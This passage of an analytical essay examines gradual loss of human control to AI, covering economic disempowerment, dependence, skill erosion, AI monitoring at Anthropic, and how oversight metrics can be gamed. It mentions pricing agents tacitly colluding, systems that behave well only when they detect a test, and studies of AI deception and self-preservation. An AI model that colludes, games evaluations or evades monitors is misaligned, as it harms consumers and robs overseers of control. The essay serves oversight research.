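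Most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and machine writing. Senators have long had staff draft for them, and a senator who tells a model what to argue and approves the result has still chosen the message. The senator also answers for it publicly, which helps meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. Someone who asks a model what position to take has given up much more control, but a detector can't distinguish the two cases.

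Many writers can each choose their own message and still be subject to a common influence. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written and AI-assisted websites were more similar in meaning than other websites, with an average similarity score 33% higher, and markedly more positive in tone. No single author chose these shifts, which may come from the tendencies of a few widely used models. However, the study compared different websites, so it can't rule out that people use AI more for cheerful subjects, such as advertising.

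In the same study, Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the spread of AI text and the rate of factual errors. But they compared monthly averages over less than three years, which could easily miss a moderate effect. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Russell and colleagues, who compared individual newspaper articles.

Software decides which article Google lists first for a particular search and which songs Deezer recommends to each listener, but people at these companies choose the software's rules and aims. Deezer's decision to exclude AI music from recommendations applied to more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. If the company reversed it, listeners might hear much more AI music the next day, even with no new uploads.

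Some effects of ranking are unintended. Research cited by He and Govindan found that search systems built on neural networks favoured machine-written text, while older systems that match words did not. A company could adopt the newer technology because it answers questions better, and in doing so give machine-written pages more readers. Its staff could correct this only if they measured what users read as well as what publishers produced.

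## When a growing share of activity does bring a loss of control

People still set most of the goals that machines serve in trading, web traffic and publishing, but that could change as machines' share of activity grows. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If machines replaced that work, human influence could weaken even if every machine did what its owner asked.

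### Why it matters that institutions need people

People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence, though less visibly, through their ordinary work and spending. Companies have to offer what people want because people have money to spend, which they get mainly by doing work that companies need. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what former workers want. A strike would also achieve little against an employer that could run without the strikers.

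Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which limits even a dictator. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and kept order with machines would depend much less on its citizens' cooperation.

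The nearest existing example is a rentier state, whose government gets much of its income from a source such as oil rather than from taxes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, such a government can act more independently of the public and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But this outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they show only a mild version of the problem.

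Ideas have also depended on people to spread them. A movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems might keep producing and spreading an idea long after it stopped benefiting anyone. This part of the argument is more speculative than the part about wages, since people still read, share and act on nearly everything that machines write.

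People can lose control of an economy even if every AI system does what it is told. If every company in a country asked its AI system to cut costs, and every system did so by replacing employees, each company would get what it asked for. But its customers would include other companies' former employees, who would have less to spend. Companies might then do better by selling to one another, and the economy could grow while less and less of it served households. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People might live comfortably on benefits or investments and still lose their influence over what the economy does.

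Retired people do little paid work, yet they have a lot of influence in many democracies because they vote and own property. So people don't lose their rights as soon as nobody needs their labour. But retired people live among younger people who expect to retire one day, and whose work the state still needs. Nobody knows whether people would keep their rights if almost no one worked.

### Why today's figures can't settle the question

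Every figure on trading, bots and articles comes from a world in which people still do most of the paid work. Decades of fairly harmless automation in that world can't show what would happen if people no longer did most of that work. Kulveit and colleagues write that the influence people have through being needed is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence".

Early wage gains may be a poor guide to how automation will eventually affect workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible path, inspired by economic simulations, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before machines can do everything. Anyone who looked at wages during the rise would conclude that automation was good for workers.

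This protects the argument from today's evidence but doesn't show that it is true, because if rising and falling wages both fit the theory, neither is strong evidence for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks gradual disempowerment into steps: people transfer important decisions to AI, their ability to direct events erodes, and they lose any realistic way to restore it. Each step needs its own evidence, and some is already available for the early ones.

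### Formal authority without real control

People can lose control without anyone taking their authority away. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls this passive loss of control, a category taken from the International AI Safety Report. People delegate important decisions to AI because of competition or because they trust its judgement, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for them to oversee effectively or intervene in.

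A city council might, for example, have an AI system draft its annual budget. The councillors can vote against the draft, but it has 40,000 linked entries and the finance office has shrunk to two people. The councillors can only find out what would happen if they moved money from roads to schools by asking the system that wrote the draft. After a few years they approve every draft, though they are still recorded as making 100% of the decisions.

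Kulveit and colleagues describe a national version, in which politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, while elections continue as before. Neither case would meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition if nobody responsible for the decisions understood the system behind them.

Tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models reveal little about how likely this kind of loss of control is. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" based on the quality of that evidence. But they considered only active loss of control, in which an AI system resists human oversight, and a model that behaved honestly in every test could still write the council's budget.

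### Dependence and lost skills

The council could regain control by dropping the system, as long as somebody else could write a budget. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such alternatives tend to disappear. A company that adopts AI works faster, its competitors have to follow, and soon the work arrives at a pace that only AI can handle. The paper compares the result to a power grid, which people can't shut off without immense harm. People can become dependent on AI in this way without ever deciding to, because each step is a sensible decision to save time or money.

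The share of work done by machines doesn't show whether an organisation depends on them. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and software settles 900 of them. If the 90 employees who used to settle those claims, each handling ten a day, still work elsewhere in the company, the insurer could switch off the software tomorrow. If it has dismissed them, an outage of ten working days would leave 9,000 claims unsettled. The software's share is 90% in both cases. A better sign of dependence is how long the insurer could operate without the software, which it could find out by turning the software off for a day.

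Hendrycks and colleagues offer arguments for this mechanism but no measurements. The Flash Crash provides one real example, since trading firms that went back to manual trading that afternoon could keep up with only some of the stocks they usually traded.

Skills can disappear even before machines are good enough to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to do the accounts in five years has less reason to train as an accountant, and a firm has less reason to train one. If the AI turns out worse than expected, the firm may have to use it anyway because there are too few accountants. The shortage also means that fewer people can tell whether the AI's accounts are right.

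A high approval rate can hide this loss. If a reviewer accepts 98% of a system's recommendations, the system may be excellent, or the reviewer may no longer be able to judge it. Planting errors among the recommendations would help distinguish these cases. A reviewer who caught 18 of 20 planted errors three years ago and catches five of 20 today has lost much of the skill, whatever the approval rate. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues measure how quickly reviewers lose this skill.

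### Many systems acting alike

Activity that is harmless when machines act independently can be dangerous when they act together. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an attack on digital thermostats could make them switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

Some simple arithmetic shows why timing matters so much. If 10,000 air conditioners use 3 kilowatts each and run half the time, they use 15 megawatts on average. If they switch independently, the standard deviation of their total demand is

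3 × √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 150 kilowatts

which is only 1% of the average. If they all switch together, demand jumps between zero and 30 megawatts. The number of switchings is the same in both cases, and so is the thermostats' share of them.

AI systems that run on the same model can act alike without being hacked. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models. Suppose 100 banks use models that each misjudge a certain type of loan on 1% of days. If the models err independently, about one bank makes the mistake on an average day, and the others can keep lending sensibly. If all the banks use one model, the average error rate is still 1%, but every bank makes the mistake on the same days.

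Buying from different suppliers may give less protection than it seems to. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and those posts entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company. This did little harm, but it suggests that models from different companies can pick up the same fault from the same online text. A regulator could look for shared faults by giving the same difficult loan applications to several banks' systems and checking whether they make the same mistakes.

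### Traders that learned not to compete

Trading programs can also coordinate without exchanging messages. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which two programs learned by trial and error how much to trade. Both programs knew the true value of an asset and could profit when the price differed from it. The market also had a trader who bought and sold at random, investors who ignored news about the asset's value, and a market maker who set the price after seeing the orders.

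The two programs could earn more by holding back, because their own orders moved the price against them. In a simplified version, the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit the programs buy raises the price by $1. If they buy *x*₁ and *x*₂ units, the first program's profit is:

profit = (12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) × *x*₁

When the programs compete, each buys four units and earns $16. In a cartel, each would buy three and earn $18. But if one bought four while the other still bought three, the first would earn $20 and the second $15. Cartels tend to break down because each member can earn more by breaking the agreement while the others keep to it.

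The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how well each action pays in each situation. After every trade, the program adjusts one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ determines how much future profits count. The programs mostly acted at random at first, then increasingly chose the action with the highest estimate. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, they could not communicate, and each program's only objective was to increase its own profit.

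Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing every run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the programs' profits were about 10% above the competitive level, or about 75% of the way to cartel profits. Even a perfect cartel would have raised profits by only about an eighth, as in the simplified example.

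The programs had learned to punish aggressive trading. When the researchers made one program trade more aggressively for a single period, it earned more at first. Both programs then traded aggressively in the next period, and both earned less than they would have by holding back. When the researchers stopped the programs from using the previous price, the extra profits disappeared.

With a lot of random trading, prices revealed too little for punishment to work, but the programs still earned extra profits. When an aggressive strategy lost money through bad luck, the program's estimate of it fell so low that the program stopped trying it, and the estimate was never corrected. A strategy that had good luck stayed in use until later results corrected its estimate. Over time, both programs stopped using aggressive strategies. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to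 the "artificial intelligence" of learned punishment. They warn that limiting the programs' memory, which might prevent the punishment, could make the stupidity worse.

People had set the programs' goal, which was profit, and the programs traded to achieve it. But nobody had chosen the resulting lack of competition, which cost other investors money and made prices less accurate.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement and so requires intent. That is a fair point about the word, but the other investors lose the same money whatever anyone calls it. The definition also matters in practice because, according to Dou and colleagues, competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, so they may have no way to act against programs that have neither.

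The results are far from showing that real markets work like this. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. The runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, and collusion generally weakened as more programs joined. None of the Dutch firms the AFM studied in 2022 used this kind of learning, although American regulators have since approved a Nasdaq order type that does. Training time may also be becoming less of an obstacle. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites research in which a newer learning method reached above-competitive prices much faster than Q-learning.

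### When AI agents do and don't keep prices high

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models instead of Q-learning programs. Agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, set prices for competing sellers. The researchers told patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and impatient ones to focus on immediate profit.

| Competing agents | Price above competitive level |
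|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Two patient agents using models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Coordination weakened when the agents had different goals or data, but hardly changed when their models differed in size. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. A market could therefore contain several AI products and still lack the kind of variety that keeps prices down. In a further test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, instructions to avoid collusion influenced the agents, so the companies that deploy them have some way to prevent it.

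The machine share matters here, but not in proportion to its size. Keppo and colleagues cite field research by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors used them. If 100 towns have two petrol stations each and half of all the stations use algorithms, the national share is 50%. If this finding holds, margins would not rise anywhere when each town has one algorithmic station, but they would rise in 50 towns when those towns have two each and the others have none. Margins that rise only where every competitor has automated, without a matching change in costs or demand, would therefore be a better warning than the national share.

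### From carrying out a choice to making it

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes three waves of automation in markets. First, algorithms replaced the clerks who handled orders, and then firms began to compete on speed. Now agents built on language models search for goods, negotiate and pay with little or no human involvement. Unlike execution algorithms, these agents can make some of the choices themselves.

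Companies have begun to delegate such choices. According to Keppo and colleagues, Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let its Claude model set prices in a small real shop.

A measure of trading activity can fail to show this change. If the pension fund's managers let an AI system pick the companies next year, algorithms will still carry out 100% of the trades, but the instruction will have changed from "sell a million shares in this company today" to something like "keep the fund growing". Anyone can check by the evening whether the system has followed the first instruction, but judging whether it has followed the second may take years. The change is visible in how much someone specifies before the system acts.

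### What the trading precedent depends on

Automated trading has grown for decades without machines taking over the economy, which is a reason for calm. But the programs were narrow. A market maker's program could offer to buy and sell shares, but it couldn't write to a regulator, hire staff or negotiate a lease. A general AI agent may be able to do many such things, so it can go wrong in many more ways, and a price band and a limit on the number of shares can't cover them all.

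Trading programs also had identifiable owners who needed permission to trade and paid for their mistakes, as Knight Capital did. Agents that trade shares still largely meet this condition, because they must go through a broker and an exchange's access controls. Other agents often don't, because people generally need no licence to have an agent shop or post online, and liability for a shopping agent's mistakes is still unsettled. Hendrycks and colleagues propose legal frameworks that would hold agents to basic constraints in the spirit of existing law.

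Kulveit and colleagues go too far when they write that AI systems operate in "a regulatory vacuum". Uuk and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that need assessment. Still, a developer's risk assessment is much less specific than a rule that blocks a particular trading order.

Exchanges may deserve more credit than trading programs for the precedent set by algorithmic trading. Aldridge cites a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random but couldn't trade at a loss. The market was almost as efficient as one with human traders, but only with that restriction in place. It's encouraging that good rules might also make unpredictable AI agents safe. But an agent that drafts a city's budget works under no comparable rule, and people would first have to agree on one.

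The trading precedent also comes from an economy that needed human work almost everywhere outside the trading system. When trading failed, engineers, regulators and judges who understood it could step in. That condition still holds for most uses of AI agents today, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to stop holding.

### Whether people can still reverse it

Institutions have adapted to automation before, as the SEC did when it approved new trading pauses after the Flash Crash. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people can hand over many decisions and still keep the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way to regain control.

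Most of the delegation in today's markets probably passes this test. The pension fund can change its broker tomorrow. The imaginary council is worse off because it still has the right to decide but has almost lost the ability to write a budget any other way.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will adapt as well in future as they have in the past, because people may have less leverage over them. Some remedies could add to the problem. If AI replaced most jobs and the government supported everyone from taxes on AI profits, citizens would rely for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Companies that profit from AI could also use some of that money to influence the law, and countries that limited AI might fall behind those that didn't.

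The Flash Crash was also unusually easy to learn from, because it was sudden and everyone in the market saw it. A gradual loss of control might never cause such a sudden, visible failure, and the people best placed to notice it might already have lost their jobs.

But this doesn't show that adaptation will fail. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The disagreement is mostly about whether institutions will act while they still can. Earlier technologies can't settle that question, because they took over particular tasks and left people with other work the economy needed.

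### How much a rising share should worry people

A rising machine share is a weak warning, because it would be likely whether or not people were losing control. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an industry is losing control of its decisions to automated systems. If it is, the machine share is almost certainly rising, with a probability of, say, 95%. If it isn't, the share is probably rising anyway, with a probability of 80%. Seeing the share rise should then increase the regulator's estimate only slightly:

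(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 12%

Next, the regulator finds that most firms in the industry could no longer operate without the systems. Suppose that, regardless of machine share, this is true of 70% of industries that are losing control and 20% of those that aren't. The estimate then rises to about 32%. These percentages are invented, but as long as harmless automation is common, evidence of dependence should raise the estimate more than a rising share does.

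A rising share is therefore a good reason to look for dependence, shared errors, unintended coordination, broader instructions and fading skills, but it doesn't measure how far any of them has gone. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the growth of what AI systems can do with the growth of people's capacity to monitor, limit and stop them. An activity share is at most a rough measure of the first and doesn't measure the second at all. An industry could go from 60% to 90% automation safely if it trained enough people to check the systems and regularly practised working without them. Another could become less able to work without its systems even if automation stayed at 60% for ten years, because the last employees who knew how to do the work by hand had retired.

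## Choosing figures that track control

A regulator or journalist who wants to track how control changes over time must choose what to count. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, most of which are activity shares that give more weight to large sums, important decisions or big audiences. A reader can use the five questions, about goals, net effects, stopping, undoing and dependence, to judge how much that weighting improves the indicators.

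### Shares weighted by money, importance or audience

Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. GDP counts the value each business adds rather than everything that changes hands, so it avoids most of the double counting in trading volume. In the pension fund example, it would include the market maker's $20,000 but not the $20 million or so of recorded trading. AI's share of GDP is therefore a better guide to net effects than its share of trades.

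The share of GDP that AI systems produce is a poor guide to whose goals the economy serves. Suppose that share is 40% in each of two countries. In one, households own the companies and spend the profits, while in the other, the companies spend nearly everything on computing equipment from one another. The share can also understate dependence on AI. Electricity, for example, makes up a small part of a rich country's GDP, but few businesses could operate for a day without it.

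The fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI is a better indicator of who sets the goals, but someone has to judge when AI has "primarily" made a decision. If a board approves an AI system's plan for a new factory, the minutes record a human decision. An analyst would need to know what the directors would have chosen without the plan, or at least how often they reject such plans. A company could also keep a $100 million purchase out of the count by splitting it into 100 purchases, each too small to be major.

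The amount that AI systems spend without human approval is relevant to whether people can stop a system in time. But a company could reduce its figure to zero by having one employee approve 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day, or about one every 14 seconds. A $4 million order of returnable shoes also adds as much to the total as a $4 million nonrefundable deposit.

The human share of widely consumed content takes audiences into account, unlike Graphite's count, but it doesn't show who chose the message. For example, an article would count as human content if a journalist wrote every word but let a chatbot pick the subject. To calculate the share, researchers would also need audience figures that mostly belong to the platforms.

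One political indicator that Kulveit and colleagues suggest is how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes, which is not a share of activity. A researcher could check whether policy changes after voters replace a government, without counting who drafted the laws. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence. Either kind could raise any of the weighted shares.

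### What usage data show about delegation

Some AI companies can observe delegation directly, because they see how people use their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, such as editing a file, but the user can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

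The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer approving every step and instead watching for trouble, which is roughly what Baum and colleagues recommend. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Not every interruption is a correction. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

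Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this as good news too. Both interpretations may be right, but if frequent interventions can indicate careful oversight and rare ones can indicate better AI, the number of interventions alone can't show whether people are in control. To judge that, we would also need to know how many errors people missed.

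The study also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for highly complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%).

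The 0.8% share of irreversible actions is less reassuring than it looks, because it counts every action equally. If an agent reads 124 documents and then accepts a binding contract, only one of its 125 actions, or 0.8%, is irreversible.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring who sets the goals. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

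The amount of work an agent does is a poor substitute for this measure. In the same data, an expert's instruction typically set off about 12 actions by Claude, and a novice's about five. But when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, each instruction set off about 16. A long chain of actions can follow from a user who knows exactly what to ask for, or from one who has left the planning to Claude.

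The study left out sessions that run without a user, where people probably make fewer of the decisions. These sessions make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude also use it mainly for automation, according to Anthropic's Economic Index. All of these figures come from one company, which relies on its own model to classify what that model did.

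### Measures that would come closer

One better measure is the share of consequential decisions that no person can reverse before they take effect. Suppose a benefits agency's software decides at midnight to stop certain payments due at 6 a.m., and the staff arrive at nine. The share is 100%. If the agency delays each decision by five working days, the share falls to zero in theory. But if the software makes 3,000 decisions in that time, and two employees need ten minutes to check each one, they can check only 480, or 16%.

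The agency would therefore have to record when each decision was made, when it took effect and how many cases its staff could realistically examine. It could game the measure by adding a delay that nobody uses to review decisions, or by classifying fewer decisions as consequential. An outside body could prevent the reclassification by setting the threshold for a consequential decision, based on the money or harm at stake.

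Another measure is the time and cost of switching a system off, and the best data would come from drills. Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop its router, and a drill might have revealed that it had no procedure for doing so. The cost depends on how long the system stays off, since overtime can clear a one-day backlog but not a three-month one. A company could make itself look independent of AI by holding the drill on a quiet Sunday with extra staff on standby. It could also switch to another supplier's AI, which would show only that it can do without one product. An unannounced drill on a day chosen by an outsider would be harder to game.

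Override records would show how often people try to change a system's decision and how often they succeed. During Xcel's thermostat lockout, successful overrides fell to zero while the machines kept working as usual. The success rate alone is easy to manipulate. Suppose people try to override 200 of 10,000 decisions and succeed 190 times, a rate of 95%. If the company then adds a long form and attempts fall to 40, all successful, the rate rises to 100% even though 150 fewer decisions are changed. A low attempt rate is also ambiguous, because people may leave a decision alone when they agree with it, don't know they can object or can no longer recognise a mistake.

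The most direct test is to change the instructions and see whether the outcome changes. A simple version is:

responsiveness = change in the outcome ÷ change requested

If someone lowers a thermostat by 3°C and the room cools by 3°C, responsiveness is 1. If a utility has locked the thermostat, responsiveness is 0. If someone raises the setting by 3°C and the room cools by 3°C, responsiveness is −1. The test detects this reversal, which the variance-based formula can miss. It also works when everyone normally wants the same thing, because the tester varies the setting.

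The city councillors with the AI-drafted budget could ask the system to move $5 million from roads to schools and check a year later how much had moved. If $1 million had moved, responsiveness would be 0.2. They would need spending records that the system hadn't produced. A supplier could game the test by choosing easy instructions or by building a system that responds well only when it detects a test. Nobody can repeat the test often on rare, irreversible decisions. The test also misses influence over the request itself, such as when a default temperature affects what office workers choose.

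### How much code AI writes at AI companies

AI companies' figures for their own code depend on what is counted, just as heavily as the figures for trades and articles do. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, then added that this was true "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated a company-wide average of about 50% of merged lines (lines accepted into the shared code). In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026).

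Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a clearer definition, counting the lines merged into production, the code that runs the company's products and systems. Claude had written more than 80% of those lines as of May 2026. The company's leaders had estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its codebase in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The Chinese article is labelled as AI-written, but a report from the news agency Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), also gives 90%.

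Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The share seems much lower elsewhere. Developers at more than 500 organisations surveyed by DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, estimated it at about 30% on average.

| Source | What it counts | Period | AI share |
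|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Merged lines at Anthropic, outside estimate | 2025 | About 50% |
| DX | Merged code at over 500 organisations, developers' estimates | Early 2026 | About 30% |
| EconoTimes | New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| Anthropic | Lines merged into production at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| 金融界 | Contributions to Anthropic's codebase | September 2026 | Over 90% |

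Anthropic's engineers probably type even less of their code than the 80% figure implies. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the engineer had typed the fifth not credited to Claude, that alone would be 1.6 times their daily output in 2024. Anthropic says the remainder includes code generated automatically by other software, and that its method misses some of Claude's work.

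A count of lines doesn't measure their importance. If an engineer writes 20 lines that determine who can read customers' data, and Claude writes 980 lines of tests, Claude's share of the lines is 98%. Counting merged changes would give a different figure, as would counting accepted suggestions, since an engineer may accept ten lines and later delete eight.

### Who sets the tasks and who checks the code

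People at Anthropic still choose most of the goals. Claude can work out a method for a loosely specified problem, but Anthropic reports large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Researchers there took 129 moments when a human researcher had chosen a poor next step, and had models propose their own. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

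A newer measure tracks how much of the work Claude leads. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, states that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 and did none of it fully autonomously. The share was below 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation.

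The 26% figure is more informative about control than the 90% figure because it reflects how broad the instructions have become. It also changed the most in 2026. If it also rose to 90%, the share of code might hardly change, but people would be deciding much less.

More code doesn't mean that research has sped up by the same amount. 金融界 reports that Anthropic's code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, up from eight times one quarter earlier, though some of that rise may come from a change in what Anthropic counted. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company didn't believe in August that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

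Whatever the exact multiple, people can't read this much code as carefully as before. Suppose a colleague spent 30 minutes a day reviewing an engineer's code in 2024. At the same pace, eight times as much code would take four hours a day, and 45 times as much would take more than 22. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it can merge. In a test on past incidents, it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. The reviewer is a useful extra check, but it may share blind spots with the Claude model that wrote the code.

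Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic and other companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is bad for productivity but mildly encouraging for control, because it suggests that reviewers still examine the code and send some of it back. A company could remove the bottleneck by reviewing less, so a sharp fall in human review time per line would be a better warning of lost control than a further rise in AI's share of the code.

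Stopping the agents also depends mostly on software. About 30,000 agents worked on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automatic system screened each action before it happened. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed only the 50 or so highest-priority ones, according to IT之家. Like the five-second halt in the E-mini, such screening can act faster than a person. But an exchange can define a six-point price move exactly, while a screening system has to judge whether an action is dangerous. A low blocking rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the screening misses a lot.

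### Whether the company could go back

Engineers can usually undo a faulty change by restoring an earlier version of the code. They can't always undo what the code did while it was running, such as exposing customers' data. Restoring an old version also gets harder as later code comes to depend on the faulty change.

Going back to writing code by hand would be much more expensive. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors. The supervising engineer estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. Without AI, Anthropic might need several times as many engineers to maintain its early-summer output. It could accept its 2024 pace instead, but its competitors probably wouldn't slow down with it.

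Anthropic would also need engineers who still understood the code. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two remarks can't show how common this is. The rate at which staff correct Claude or take over from it has fallen for a year, which Anthropic treats as evidence that the code works. Claude's success rates support this, though a Claude model judges success. Staff would also correct Claude less often if they had become less able to spot mistakes.

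The share of code written by AI is more informative about control than trading volume is. Merged code keeps running until someone changes it, and engineers build more code on top, whereas a market maker's purchases and sales cancel out by evening. Some code at an AI company also trains, tests and monitors the next models. A trading program doesn't rewrite the exchange's circuit breakers, but a coding agent may well work on the software meant to constrain later agents. If people stopped understanding that software, they could lose the ability to notice other failures.

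The most important figures are still missing: what fraction of merged changes a person reads in full, how often reviewers reject Claude's work on safety-critical code, and how long Anthropic could operate without AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let independent evaluators monitor its published measures from inside the company, which could at least reduce its reliance on Claude's ratings of Claude.

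Each year, those evaluators could also pick merged changes at random, plant a fault in a copy of each, and time how long engineers take to find and repair it without AI. If the repairs took twice as long as the year before, on code of similar difficulty, people would be losing their ability to take over, even if Claude's share of the code had stayed at 90%.
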